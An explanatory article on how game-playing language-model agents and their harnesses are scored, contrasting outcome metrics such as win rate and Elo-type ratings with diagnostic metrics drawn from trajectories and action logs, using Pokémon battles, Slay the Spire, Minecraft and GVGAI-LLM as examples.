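# Diagnostic metrics for game-playing language-model agents: finding the failures that win rate and task success hide

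## Game-playing language models and how they are scored

A large language model is a program, trained on a very large body of writing, that writes text one fragment at a time. It cannot play a game on its own because it has no view of the screen and no controller. Researchers add software that supplies both, and the model and software together are called a *game agent*. The games range from chess and poker to Minecraft and Pokémon. They are suitable for testing because their rules are fixed, anyone can restart them, and most give a clear result.

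The software around the model, called the *harness*, consists of prompts (the written instructions and descriptions that the model receives), a memory store, a screen reader, an executor that presses the buttons, and tools such as a route-finder. Its importance became clear in 2025, when models from several companies played Pokémon role-playing games. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro finished Pokémon Blue in 406 hours, and OpenAI's GPT-5 finished its game in 6,470 steps (Karten, Grigsby and colleagues, *The PokeAgent Challenge*, 2026). The demonstrations used different games, harnesses and measures, so nobody could tell how much of a result came from the model. Karten and colleagues ran a competition later that year that included a race through the opening of Pokémon Emerald, and no model made much progress in it without an elaborate harness. A score therefore measures the model and harness together,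 even when a leaderboard lists only the model.

### One turn of play

A Pokémon battle is a convenient first example because text can describe all of it. Each player has six creatures, one on the field and the rest in reserve. On every turn, both players simultaneously choose either to use one of the active creature's four moves or to switch to a creature in reserve. A creature faints when its hit points reach zero, and a player loses when their whole team has fainted. Attacks and creatures have types, such as water or fire, and the pairing determines whether an attack does double, normal, half or no damage. Switching uses up the turn and exposes the incoming creature to any attack the opponent makes that turn.

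*PokéLLMon* (Hu, Huang and Liu, 2024) connected language models to Pokémon Showdown, an online battle simulator. Each turn, the Showdown server sends a message that reports what just happened and asks for an action. The harness parses the message, updates its record of the battle, and writes that record as text in four parts: the agent's team, what the agent knows of the opponent's team, field conditions such as weather, and a history of recent turns. The model reads this text, may reason in writing, and names an action. In *Large Language Models as Pokémon Battle Agents* (2025), the answer has two fields, one for "move" or "switch" and the other for the name of the move or creature. The harness passes the choice to the server, which carries out both players' choices and sends the next message.

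Games with graphics need a longer cycle. *GameWorld* (Ouyang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) includes 34 browser games with 170 tasks and runs each round in eight steps. The harness captures a screenshot, optionally pauses the game, queries the model, resumes the game, parses the answer into an executable action, performs it in the browser, records the game's internal variables, and checks progress against the task. Without the pause, a slow model in a fast game faces a worse position by the time it acts, so its score reflects its speed as well as the quality of its decisions.

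### Memory, reasoning and the perception-action interface

Hu, Huang and colleagues divide a game-playing language-model agent into three components in *A Survey on Large Language Model-Based Game Agents*. The survey first appeared in 2024 and now covers papers up to June 2026.

Memory comes in two forms. *Working memory* is the text in the model's context window (the input it can take in at once) and any notes that the harness carries over from the last few turns. It can overflow, so many harnesses replace a long history with a summary, which is called *compaction*. It can also fail when the relevant events are still in the window but the agent drops its plan anyway. *Long-term memory* outlasts the window and often the game. Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, saves programs that worked and later looks them up by their descriptions. The agent has to choose what to save, organise it,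 and find the right item when it needs it, and each of these steps can fail separately.

Reasoning turns what the agent sees and remembers into a plan and a choice. The basic technique is *chain-of-thought* prompting, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Some agents generate several answers and choose one by vote. Others review a failed attempt before trying again. Developers can also train the model on game records or rewards from play.

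The *perception-action interface* converts the game state into input for the model, and the model's answer into a legal move. The input may be text, images, or a list of variables such as health and position. A list of variables is precise and takes little compute to process, but the model can't see anything the designers left off it. The move may be a choice from a menu, a series of keystrokes or executable code. An error in either conversion can make a sound decision fail.

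These boundaries are partly conventional. *A Survey on Game Playing Agents and Large Models* (2024) divides the same loop into perception, inference and action, and includes memory in inference. Separating memory from inference is still more useful for tracing faults, because a forgotten plan and a bad inference need different repairs.

Which component comes under most strain depends on the game. Hu and colleagues' survey distinguishes six genres and names one main difficulty for each.

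| Genre | Main difficulty | What the agent has to do | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | Low-latency response | Act within a fraction of a second | Atari games, Street Fighter |
| Adventure | Stateful world modelling | Keep track of places, items and unmet conditions | TextWorld, Red Dead Redemption II |
| Role-playing | Role fidelity | Speak and act consistently with an assigned character | Werewolf, Diplomacy |
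| Strategy | Opponent-aware planning | Anticipate an adversary several steps ahead | Chess, poker, Pokémon battles, StarCraft II |
| Simulation | Dynamics fidelity | Behave as the simulated society or system would | Generative Agents, CivRealm |
| Sandbox | Open-ended goal progression | Set its own goals and build up skills | Minecraft, Crafter |

A game's genre is little more than a first guess about where to look for failures, because genres and difficulties don't match neatly in places. The survey counts Pokémon battles as strategy but puts the Pokémon Red adventure under role-playing. The difficulty it describes for Pokémon Red is remembering the storyline, the items and the towns already visited, which it calls world modelling in the row above.

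### Outcome metrics

An *outcome metric* is a number that depends only on the result. The simplest is the *win rate*, which is games won divided by games played. PokéLLMon won 51 of its 105 battles against human players on Showdown's ranked ladder in January 2024, a win rate of 48.57%.

Where there is no opponent, researchers use *task success*, the share of runs that reach a set target. That treats a near miss and a hopeless run alike, so many benchmarks add a *progress score*. Ouyang and colleagues compute it for each run as

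progress = (best score reached − starting score) / (target score − starting score)

and clip the result to lie between 0 and 1. One of their agents, collecting blocks in a Minecraft clone, reached 90% of its target before the actions ran out; the run counts 0.9 for progress and nothing for success. The gap between the two measures is wide in general. In their April 2026 results the best agent, built on Gemini-3-Flash-Preview, averaged 41.9% progress and 21.2% success. A human novice with the same budget of 100 actions per task managed 64.1% and 55.3%, though that novice was a single postgraduate student.

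A *milestone score* measures progress in games with a storyline. Karten and colleagues mark fifteen points on the route from the first town of Pokémon Emerald to the defeat of the first gym leader, and record the percentage that an agent passes. Agents that pass all fifteen are ranked by completion time, with the number of actions as tie-breaker.

Raw scores from different games have no common unit. A *normalised score* or reward puts them on one scale by relating each to a reference value. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026) uses a reference score for each game to do this before averaging across games. *CivBench* (2026), which tests agents on the strategy game Civilization VI, divides the agent's final score by the winner's. GPT-5.4 lost all eight of its CivBench games, so its win rate is zero, but the normalised score still shows how close each defeat was.

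The remaining family is the *Elo-type rating*, which estimates a player's strength from results against opponents whose strength is also estimated. Under the standard Elo formula, a player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 0.76 per game. Ratings are needed on ladders that match players of similar strength, because almost everyone there wins about half the time. *Human-Level Competitive Pokémon via Scalable Offline Reinforcement Learning with Transformers* (2025) makes this point about PokéLLMon's 49% win rate. Showdown publishes two alternatives: Glicko-1, which attaches an uncertainty to each rating, and GXE, the expected chance of beating a randomly drawn opponent. Karten and colleagues prefer a Bradley–Terry model for their own contest, in which agents stay fixed and meet often. The model gives every agent a strength *s*, sets the probability that A beats B at *s*A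 / (*s*A + *s*B), and finds the strengths that best fit the whole history of battles. Ratings also allow comparison with people. *PokéChamp* (2025) projects an Elo of 1300–1500 for its agent, somewhere between the top 30% and the top 10% of players.

### Diagnostic metrics and the trajectory

A *diagnostic metric* is a number computed from how the agent played, meant to show where or why it fails. GameWorld's *invalid action rate* is about as plain as they come:

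invalid action rate = 1 − (valid actions / proposed actions)

An action is invalid if the harness cannot execute it, either because the model wrote prose instead of a command or because it tried to use a control that the game does not have. In the April 2026 results, two agents, built on GLM-4.6V and Qwen3-VL-235B, chose from the same lists of named actions and reached the same average progress, 30.8%. But GLM-4.6V's invalid action rate was 8.3%, or about one action in twelve, while Qwen's was below 0.1%.

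Most of GLM-4.6V's invalid actions were answers with no usable command. Ouyang and colleagues give overlong reasoning as a typical cause of such failures, because the model reaches its output limit before it finishes reasoning. The interface may still be at fault, since a metric can locate a failure precisely in the log without identifying its cause.

Other diagnostic metrics need a *reference player*, such as a solver, a game engine, a random player or a human, to give them a scale. *Experience-Sensitive Game Learning* (2026) reconstructs the legal moves at every logged position and compares the agent's move with the one a simple greedy program would make. It uses this comparison because most of its agents won none of their first ten games and none of their last ten, so win rate could not show whether their play had changed.

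All such measures draw on the *trajectory*, the full ordered record of the states, model outputs, actions and rewards in one run. A GameWorld round produces the prompt, the screenshot, the model's reasoning, the action and a snapshot of the game's variables. For a Mario-style game, the snapshot includes the score, the level, the character's position and speed, lives, coins and the number of enemies alive. Public records tend to contain less. Showdown's replays record a battle as a spectator sees it, so Karten and colleagues had to infer what each player privately knew to rebuild more than four million trajectories from the players' own points of view.

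### Two ways to lose one battle

In an invented battle, two agents with identical teams face the same opponent. By turn 21, each agent has two creatures left: Sandslash, a ground type, on the field, and Electrode, a very fast electric type, in reserve. The opponent has only Gyarados left, which is both a water and a flying type. Ground attacks do nothing to flying types, but electric attacks would finish Gyarados quickly. The right play is to switch to Electrode once and then attack.

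Neither agent does so. The opponent makes the same choices in both battles, starting with two uses of Dragon Dance, a move that raises attack and speed. The entries below use the terms of Showdown's log, which are listed on a documentation page titled *battle protocol*.

| Turn | Opponent, both battles | Agent A's log | Agent B's log |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | move: Dragon Dance | switch: Electrode | move: Earthquake; immune |
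| 22 | move: Dragon Dance | switch: Sandslash | move: Earthquake; immune |
| 23 | move: Waterfall | switch: Electrode; faint: Electrode; switch: Sandslash (forced) | supereffective; faint: Sandslash; switch: Electrode (forced) |
| 24 | move: Waterfall | supereffective; faint: Sandslash; win: opponent | faint: Electrode; win: opponent |

Both agents score the same on every outcome metric. They lose on turn 24, with five of the opponent's creatures down and none of their own standing. They differ in their *switch* and *immune* entries. Agent A chose to switch on three consecutive turns and never attacked, while Agent B never chose to switch and twice used an attack that could not work. Replacing a fainted creature also appears as a switch, so Agent A has four switch entries and Agent B has one. Only the chosen switches, three for Agent A and none for Agent B, belong in a *switching rate*, the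 share of turns that an agent spends switching.

To trace the symptom to a component, an investigator has to read the rest of the trajectory. If Agent B's prompt listed Gyarados as water and flying, and the model wrote that a ground attack would hurt it, the fault lies in the model's reasoning or its knowledge of the game. If the harness left out the second type, the fault lies in the interface. The repeated attack on turn 22 also makes it unclear whether the model ever received the immunity notice. Hu, Huang and Liu saw a real case of this. Their agent kept using a water attack on a Toxicroak whose special ability cancels water damage, and the harness had not passed on the "Immune" message that a human player would have seen.

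Agent A's behaviour is harder to classify because its three switch entries fit two explanations. Hu, Huang and Liu call the behaviour *panic switching* and connect it with chain-of-thought reasoning, in which their agent dwelt on how dangerous the opposing creature was and then switched its own creature out. The suggested repair is to take a vote among several independently generated answers. Hu and colleagues' survey discusses the same behaviour under working memory, as a failure to hold on to the previous turn's plan, and the suggested repair is to copy the last turn's reasoning into the next prompt.

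## Why a win rate cannot show where or why an agent fails

The two agents in the invented battle lost in opposite ways but got the same score. This can happen in most games because an agent must get through several parts in sequence, and many combinations of high and low success rates on those parts multiply to the same win rate. Small samples, luck and averaging also make the win rate itself less informative.

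### The same percentage from different agents

Suppose a game has three stages, and an agent that fails any of them loses. Write *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃ for its chances of surviving each stage once it has got there. Then

win rate = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃

An uneven agent survives each of the first two stages nine times in ten and the last stage one time in four, so it wins 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.25 = 20.25% of its games. An even agent survives every stage with probability 0.59 and wins 0.59³, or about 20.5%. It would take roughly 300,000 games from each agent to tell those two win rates apart reliably. A record of where the games ended separates them after about thirty. Over 10,000 games the expected numbers are:

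| | Uneven agent: games reaching it | Uneven agent: losses there | Even agent: games reaching it | Even agent: losses there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 4,100 |
| Stage 2 | 9,000 | 900 | 5,900 | 2,419 |
| Stage 3 | 8,100 | 6,075 | 3,481 | 1,427 |
| Victory | 2,025 | | 2,054 | |

The two agents need different repairs. Raising the uneven agent's survival in stage 3 by ten percentage points adds 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 8.1 points, to its win rate. The same improvement in stage 1 adds only 2.25 points. For the even agent, a ten-point improvement in any stage adds about 3.5 points. In general, a small improvement *d* in one stage adds *d* × (win rate / that stage's survival), so improving the stage with the lowest survival raises the win rate most. This assumes that every stage is equally easy to improve and that improving one does not affect the others. Real games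 often violate these assumptions.

Counting losses is not enough to find that stage. The even agent loses almost three times as many games in stage 1 as in stage 3, although both are equally hard for it, because fewer games reach stage 3. Chen and Xie (2026), in *Zero-Search Reinforcement Learning for Slay the Spire 2 with Failure-Driven Restarts*, give an example in which the count is misleading. An agent survives one stage with probability 0.6 and the next with probability 0.5. Out of 1,000 games, it loses 400 in the first stage and 300 in the second, so a developer going by losses would train the agent on the first. But raising the first probability from 0.6 to 0.7 increases the win rate from 30% to 35%, while raising the second from 0.5 to 0.6 increases it to 36%. Dividing each stage's losses by the number of games that reach it gives failure rates of 40% and 50%, which correctly rank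 the second stage above the first.

Even a correct failure rate shows only where an agent fails, not why. The uneven agent's survival rate of 0.25 in stage 3 could result from a plan lost in compaction, a misjudged opponent, or a detail missing from the harness's description.

### Late bosses in Slay the Spire

*Slay the Spire*, a single-player card game, has stages of this kind, and researchers tested many agents on it and its sequel in 2026. *AlphaDefect* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes the sequel's rules. A playthrough, called a run, starts with a small, weak deck and goes through three acts. Each act is a branching map of rooms that ends in a fight with a powerful enemy, the boss. A complete run covers about 50 floors, but a run ends early if the player dies.

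In a fight the player draws cards each turn and spends a limited amount of energy to play them. Some cards do damage and others block it. The game shows each enemy's intended next move, so the player can prepare for an attack. After most fights the player may add one of several cards to the deck or decline them all. Between fights the player can find shops, rest sites that offer a choice between recovering hit points and upgrading a card, and *relics*, which have permanent effects. Each *potion* can be used only once. The player chooses one of several characters, each with its own cards, and a difficulty level called *Ascension*. The sequel's hardest standard setting, Ascension 10, ends the run with two bosses in a row.

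A run with the Defect character takes around 800 decisions, about 85% of them in combat. Far fewer decisions determine whether the run is won or lost. Chen and Xie trained a small neural network, not a language model, to choose every action without searching ahead. In an early measurement with the Ironclad character at the easiest setting, the third-act boss fight accounted for 7% of the network's decisions and 59% of its losses. The network lost about nineteen times as often per decision there as in the rest of the game.

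Their later figures show why the number of visits matters. In 100 runs at Ascension 10 by an earlier version of the Ironclad network, the second of the two final bosses ended 25 runs and the first act's boss ended 19. Those counts are similar, but only runs that had beaten everything else could reach the second final boss. If the network won about 12 of the 100 runs, which is close to what a later version managed on other games, then about 37 runs reached that boss and two thirds of them died there. On the same assumption, the first act's boss ended between 19% and 34% of the runs that reached it.

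Comparing win rates at neighbouring difficulty levels gives a rough check. With the Ironclad, the released networks won 39.3% of runs at Ascension 9, which has one final boss, and 15.6% at Ascension 10, which adds a second. With the Regent, they won 30.1% and 12.5%. If the second boss is the only change, the networks beat it about 40% of the time when they reach it. Win rates can help locate a failure here only because the game's designers added one obstacle at a time.

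A run may also end long after the mistake that caused the loss. The final bosses have many hit points and require a deck whose damage grows during the fight, but different cards tend to help most on early floors. Chen and Xie point out that a badly built deck can make the last fights unwinnable however well the agent plays them. To account for this, their records assign 65% of the blame for every combat loss to that kind of fight and 35% to the start of the act, which represents the deck-building since then. This split is a convention, and it would be the same whether the agent lost through one careless turn or the run was already hopeless twenty floors earlier.

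### Floors and ceilings

A win rate also stops distinguishing agents when nearly all of them win or nearly all of them lose. Both problems appear in SpireClimb, a benchmark published in October 2026 by the research organisation Epoch AI, in which language models play *Slay the Spire* by looking at the screen and clicking. Chen (2026), in *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?*, reports that frontier models could barely beat the game a few months earlier and now win over 90% of runs at the easiest setting, but at most 20% at the hardest. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that GPT-6 Astra won 98% of its runs at base difficulty. At the hardest setting, GPT-6.1 Sol won 20%, Astra won 17%, and the other models won almost none.

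Win rate has a *ceiling effect* when agents win almost every run. A tester needs about 2,300 runs from each agent to tell a 98% win rate from a 99% one with reasonable confidence. The 98% agent may still waste potions or take bad fights, because an agent can do both and still win on the easiest setting. Win rate also has a *floor effect* when agents almost never win, since a model that dies on the third floor and a model that dies in front of the last boss both score zero. SpireBench, which tests language models on the original game at its hardest level, Ascension 20, has to distinguish between models in this low range.

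Changing the difficulty helps by moving agents' win rates away from 0% or 100%. Chen and Xie's networks averaged 80.2% over five characters at Ascension 0, then 71.5%, 51.8%, 22.8% and 8.1% at levels 4, 8, 9 and 10. The middle of that range leaves room for an agent to do better or worse. However, the harder levels have different obstacles, which makes them partly different games, so the most convenient level for measurement may not be the one where the interesting failure occurs.

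A high win rate doesn't show where or why an agent fails either. 8e9f's *Amber Eye* describes an engine that was trained from scratch and uses search. It won 90 of 100 runs at the original game's hardest setting, where Epoch AI estimates that top human players win 85%. The developer still criticizes one of the 100 runs, in which a viewer found, by watching, that the engine preserved its resources poorly and made a weak position worse.

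The extreme case is a task that an agent has completed once. *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, October 2026) reports that four language-model agents, starting with no items, defeated the Ender Dragon, the game's final opponent. Task success for the run is 1, the maximum, although the run took 27 hours 14 minutes and the agents died 605 times. The paper also gives the time at which the first of the four agents reached each of thirteen steps. The team had blaze rods, one ingredient of the items that lead to the dragon, after 4 hours 17 minutes, but didn't make the items until 10 hours 43 minutes. It entered the dragon's dimension at 13 hours 33 minutes and took another 13 hours to destroy the ten crystals that heal the dragon. These two steps took 71% of the total time, so somebody looking for a fault would start with them, although the timings don't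 show whether the agents had a poor plan or had trouble carrying out a good one.

### Few games and a lot of luck

Language models are slow and expensive players, so many published win rates rest on a handful of games. An agent that has lost all five of its games has a win rate of zero, but its real chance of winning could be well above that. The usual textbook interval,

observed rate ± 1.96 × √(observed rate × (1 − observed rate) / *n*)

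is useless here. With an observed rate of zero it has no width at all, as if five games had settled the matter.

The *Wilson interval* avoids this by putting the unknown true rate *p*, in place of the observed rate, under the square root. It contains every *p* for which the observed result lies within 1.96 standard errors. For zero wins in *n* games, the condition is

*p* ≤ 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

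Squaring both sides, dividing by *p* and collecting terms gives

*p* ≤ 1.96² / (*n* + 1.96²) = 3.84 / (*n* + 3.84)

With *n* = 5, the upper limit is 3.84 / 8.84, or about 43%. An agent that wins 43% of its games would lose all five about 6% of the time. For the eight games that GPT-5.4 lost in CivBench, the limit is 32%. The formula works in reverse for successes, so one win in one attempt, such as the dragon's defeat taken by itself, is compatible with a true success rate as low as 21%.

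The interval can also show that luck is unlikely to explain the difference between two results. Mantell and Stewart report that GPT-6 Astra won 35% of SpireClimb runs at the sequel's hardest setting. In Chen and Xie's test, the same model won none of its eleven games at that setting, so the upper limit of the interval is 26%. An agent with a true win rate of 35% would lose eleven games in a row less than once in a hundred tries, so the difference probably has another cause. SpireClimb supplies screenshots and access to the game's wiki, while Chen and Xie described the game in text. The mix of characters may also have mattered. The two win rates cannot show which of these factors caused the difference.

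Playing more games narrows the interval slowly. Estimating a 20% win rate to within five percentage points takes about 250 runs. In *Slay the Spire*, much of that play is needed to average out luck, since the seed (the number from which the game generates its random events) affects the enemies, the cards on offer and the order in which they appear. An agent can win after poor decisions or lose after good ones, and Chen and colleagues, the AlphaDefect group, conclude that a single result is weak evidence about the decisions behind it.

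A common remedy is to have both agents play the same seeds and look only at the seeds where their results differ. Chen and Xie did this for their Ironclad network before and after extra training. On 2,560 seeds, the newer version won 399 runs and the older one won 317. The newer version alone won 269 seeds, and the older one alone won 187. This is solid evidence of improvement, but single games can still mislead. Anyone who studied by hand a few of the 187 seeds that only the older version won could easily have invented a reason why the extra training had done harm.

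### Averages over unlike tasks

Benchmarks usually report one number for many tasks. BALROG, a collection of games for language models, gives each run a progression score from 0 to 100 and averages over runs. According to Epoch AI, its games range from BabyAI, which takes dozens of steps, to NetHack, which can take thousands. Partial credit makes scores less likely to cluster near zero, but the average can still hide where an agent fails. An agent that scored 95 in BabyAI and 5 in NetHack would average 50 over the two, the same as an agent that scored 50 in both, even though the first has a problem with long games that the second doesn't.

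An average can also hide that which agent is better depends on the conditions. The extra training that made Chen and Xie's Ironclad network better at Ascension 10 also raised its wins at Ascension 8, from 329 to 370 out of 512, but at Ascension 0 its wins fell from 479 to 460, a drop that was unlikely to be chance. Similarly, KradleBench, a Minecraft benchmark of November 2026, ranks models differently for combat than overall. Averaging over characters can hide where a gain came from. The mean win rate at Ascension 10 rose from 6.3% to 8.1%, but almost all of the rise came from two of the five characters, and two others had received no extra training.

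An average also doesn't show how much of an agent's success comes from reasoning and how much from memorised advice. *Slay the Spire* is nearly ten years old, so a model may have read a great deal of advice about it. In *A Survey on Large Language Model-Based Social Agents in Game-Theoretic Scenarios*, Feng, Dou and colleagues (2024) warn that classic games may already be in the training text, in which case good results would overstate the model's strategic reasoning. Epoch AI tried to check for this by testing on the sequel. Astra's 35% there suggests that its results on the original don't come from memorised advice alone. However, the sequel's hardest setting is also easier than the original's, so the comparison can't show how much the advice contributed.

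### Repaired win rates

Several metrics adjust the win rate to make it more informative. An *efficiency-adjusted* win rate gives less credit for wins that use more resources. One version scores each win as the unused fraction of a turn limit and each loss as 0, so a win after 10 of 50 turns scores 0.8 and a win after 40 scores 0.2. This can separate agents that win every game. But it also rewards speed, even in games where slow, careful play may be correct, and it treats all losses alike. For the Minecraft run, it would show that the team was slow, but not that half the time went on the crystals.

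A *comeback* rate looks only at games in which the agent was behind at some point:

comeback rate = wins after being behind / games in which the agent was behind

The comeback rate, the share of games an agent wins after falling behind, is closer to a diagnostic metric because it isolates one type of situation and counts only the games in which it arises. It requires a definition of "behind", and so a way to evaluate positions. Comparing agents by their comeback rates can also mislead. Suppose one agent falls behind in 10 games out of 100 and wins 2 of them, a comeback rate of 20%, while another falls behind in 60 and wins 24, a rate of 40%. The first agent may fall behind only when its luck is terrible, while the second may make small mistakes that leave it in positions from which any competent player could recover.

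A *weighted* win rate counts victories over stronger opponents or at harder settings for more:

weighted win rate = sum of the weights of games won / sum of the weights of all games

A weighted win rate corrects for unequal opposition, but the result depends on the weights. With equal weights for Ascension 0 and Ascension 8, Chen and Xie's newer Ironclad network comes out ahead of the older one, with 830 wins to 808. The older network comes out ahead if Ascension 0, the easier level, is weighted more than about 2.2 times as heavily, perhaps because most people play there.

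All of these measures still add up results. They are appealing because they work in almost any game. Feng and colleagues distinguish game-agnostic evaluation, which uses universal measures of the outcome, from game-specific evaluation, which uses measures designed for one kind of game. Locating a failure nearly always requires game-specific evaluation, because someone has to decide what counts as a stage, a resource or a mistake.

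### What a diagnostic metric needs

That freedom to decide makes it easy to produce bad metrics, and it seems reasonable to ask a few things of any new one.

Other people should be able to compute a diagnostic metric from the logs. This is a modest requirement, but published records often don't meet it. Chen and Xie could not check individual SpireClimb runs because the published data did not link to the run logs. They also played eight Defect games with Astra in a similar setting and won none, but they did not keep the seeds or screenshots. So the most interesting disagreement about Astra's play can't be settled from what either group has released. The runs of Chen and Xie's own networks, however, can be replayed exactly from the seed and the list of chosen actions.

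A count should also be divided by the number of opportunities. An agent that drinks three potions in a run may be using all the potions it finds or hoarding most of them, depending on how many it found and how many dangerous fights it had. The boss figures above had the same problem.

A reference player then sets the scale:

anchored score = (agent − random player) / (reference player − random player)

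If an agent picks the best of four cards 40% of the time, a random player 25% and a strong human 70%, the anchored score is (40 − 25)/(70 − 25), or one third. Epoch AI does something similar when it combines benchmarks, setting random guessing on multiple-choice tests to zero. The choice of reference can change the conclusion. In the versions of the sequel that the AlphaDefect group examined, runs uploaded to a public site by players of all levels won between 11% and 20% of the time at Ascension 10. Epoch AI estimates that top players win about 95% of the time in the sequel. Astra's 35% is well above the first figure and far below the second.

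The hardest requirement is that a metric computed on one set of games should help predict results on games that weren't used to design it. Even a metric that does this may not measure a cause of winning. Agents that finish fights with many hit points probably win more runs, but a strong deck produces both, so telling a model to protect its hit points might have no effect or lower its win rate. Changing the behaviour and measuring whether the win rate changes gives better evidence.

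### The case for counting only wins

A sceptic can object that if the win rate is the final test, the other metrics are unnecessary. On this view, a developer wants an agent to win, and a strange style that wins is not a fault. The AlphaDefect group's work is good support for this view. Their networks learned mainly from rewards for beating bosses and completing runs, and won 62–77% of runs at Ascension 10 without search. The group found out which parts of the system mattered without a diagnostic metric, by removing them one at a time and looking at the win rate. Without the identities of cards, relics and enemies, the Ironclad network never won. Without the consequences that the game engine computes for it, such as each card's damage after all modifiers, its win rate fell by 8.3 percentage points.

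The sceptic's second objection is that a researcher who uses many metrics can find a difference that arose by chance, then come up with a reason why that metric was the important one. Suppose the researcher compares two equally good agents on twenty independent metrics, each with a 5% chance of showing a difference by accident. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

Choosing metrics before seeing the results guards against inventing stories to fit them. Chen and Xie did this for win rates. Before the final training began, they fixed the protocol and named a single candidate network from each run. They never scored a network on the games they had used to select it, and they used a stricter significance threshold when making several comparisons. The same approach would work for switching rates or potion use. A metric that somebody discovers while browsing logs can still be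 useful, but it needs to be tested on new games before it counts as evidence.

The argument that results are enough works best for agents that run quickly and already win. Chen and Xie's network makes a decision in about 25 milliseconds. GPT-6 Astra, in their text interface, took a median of 13.7 seconds, so a full run of 800 decisions would take around three hours, and the 250 runs needed for a reasonably precise win rate would take a month if played one after another. Developers also learn little from removing components when an agent's win rate is already zero, because it cannot fall further. Testers can switch to an easier setting, but then they learn about failures at that setting instead of the harder one. AgenticSTS, which studies language-model agents with limited memory, plays mainly at the sequel's easiest setting.

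Chen and Xie used 18 training runs to test whether it helps to know where runs fail. Some networks practised from saved positions chosen in proportion to where complete runs had been lost, while others practised equally from all kinds of position. For the Regent, practice guided by losses gave a higher win rate from each of three random starting points, by 3.6 percentage points on average. For another character, the Silent, the effect was small and changed sign. This is modest evidence that it helps, and the measure of failure was rather crude. It counted losses without dividing them by visits, which is the same flaw as in their two-stage example.

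## Measures of movement and exploration taken from action logs

The diagnostic metrics that are easiest to compute use only the *action log*, the part of the trajectory that lists each action and the game's response. They require no expert and no access to the model's reasoning, so researchers can compute them for thousands of runs. Most of them count either steps that achieved nothing or places the agent never visited and options it never tried.

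### Steps that change something

*GVGAI-LLM* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) adapts 118 two-dimensional arcade games so that language models can play them as text. Each turn, the model receives the level as a grid of symbols, with one letter for the player's character, another for walls, and so on. The prompt also contains the rules in English, a key to the symbols, the coordinates of objects, and the available actions. In the basic setting, the prompt contains nothing about earlier turns.

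Their main log measure is the *meaningful step ratio*:

meaningful step ratio = meaningful steps / all steps

A step is meaningful if it changes the reward or the visible grid, so waiting and walking into a wall don't count. Moves that cancel each other within four steps, such as going right and then left, also don't count. Li and colleagues chose four steps because that is long enough to include two back-and-forth pairs and short enough to exclude most deliberate changes of direction.

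The second measure, *step efficiency*, describes how quickly an agent wins:

step efficiency = 1 − (average steps in won runs / steps in the longest run on that level)

Here is an invented log of ten moves, in which an agent has to collect a key and reach an exit.

| Move | Action | Result | Meaningful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | moves | yes |
| 2 | up | moves | no, move 3 cancels it |
| 3 | down | moves back | no, it cancels move 2 |
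| 4 | right | hits a wall | no |
| 5 | right | hits a wall | no |
| 6 | down | moves | yes |
| 7 | right | picks up the key | yes |
| 8 | wait | nothing | no |
| 9 | right | moves | yes |
| 10 | right | reaches the exit and wins | yes |

Five of the ten steps are meaningful, so the ratio is 50%. Without the rule about cancelled moves it would be 70%.

Step efficiency needs more than one run. If this were the only run on the level, the formula would give a win the worst possible value, 1 − 10/10 = 0. Suppose the agent plays twice more, winning in 14 moves and losing after 40. The average win takes 12 moves, so the efficiency is 1 − 12/40, or 0.70. If the lost run had ended after 16 moves, the efficiency would be 1 − 12/16, or 0.25, although the two wins are the same. An agent can therefore look more efficient because its losing run lasted longer. Comparing the agent's action count with a human's,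 as the puzzle-game benchmark ARC-AGI-3 does, avoids this problem.

### Busy agents that lose

The results for all 118 games come from GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024 that is far weaker than current ones. It played up to five levels of each game, twice each. On average about half its steps were meaningful (49.7%), and it won 10.3% of its games. The relation between the two figures varied a great deal from game to game:

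| Game | Meaningful steps | Games won | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infection | 96.3% | 80% | 0.607 |
| Plants | 93.1% | 0% | 0.318 |
| Freeway | 90.6% | 0% | 0.275 |
| Brainman | 62.9% | 0% | 0.450 |
| Pokemon | 48.5% | 80% | 0.462 |
| Surround | 22.1% | 100% | 0.349 |

Pokemon here is one of the arcade games, not the battle simulator. Each win percentage comes from at most ten games, and an agent that loses all ten could still have a true win rate of up to 28%. Even so, the difference between Plants and Pokemon is too large to be due to chance.

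Differences between the games probably explain much of this variation. Almost any move a character makes in an open field is a meaningful step, while one in a narrow maze will often hit walls. Some games may also reward waiting. The ratio is therefore more useful for comparing two agents in the same game than for comparing one agent across two games.

The last column of the table is a plain average of four numbers: the meaningful step ratio, the reward, the win rate, and the number of steps, inverted so that shorter runs score higher. This average hides much of the detail in the separate measures. GPT-4o-mini won every game of Surround and no game of Brainman, yet its overall score is higher for Brainman. A win rate of 100% adds only 0.25 to the average, and a quick defeat raises the average because the run is short.

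The published efficiency figures also don't fit the formula. Aliens has an efficiency of 0.705 in a set of runs with no wins, so there was no average winning time to use in the formula. In alphabetical order, every game from Lemmings onward except one has an efficiency of exactly zero, including games that the model usually won. This looks like a processing mistake, and the column is not a sound basis for conclusions.

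Li and colleagues also tested nine models, including the stronger Gemini-3-Flash, on six of the games. Across 2,250 runs, winning had a correlation of 0.21 with the meaningful step ratio, −0.18 with the distance travelled, and −0.28 with the number of steps. (A correlation of 1 or −1 is a perfect straight-line relation, and 0 means no such relation.) The number of steps, which had the strongest correlation, accounts for only about 8% of the variation in winning. Li and colleagues take the weak correlations as evidence that the measures capture different aspects of play. That is a fair reading, but the correlations could also be weak because the measures are irrelevant to how well an agent plays.

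Their comparison of 347 won runs with 1,899 lost ones is more informative. The agent's position didn't change on 46% of steps in won runs and 62% in lost runs. The longest streak of such steps averaged 14 in won runs and 137 in lost runs. Part of that gap comes from run length, since a win ends the run while a stuck agent continues until it runs out of steps. Still, a hundred consecutive steps against a wall clearly indicates a problem, and a simple program can detect it.

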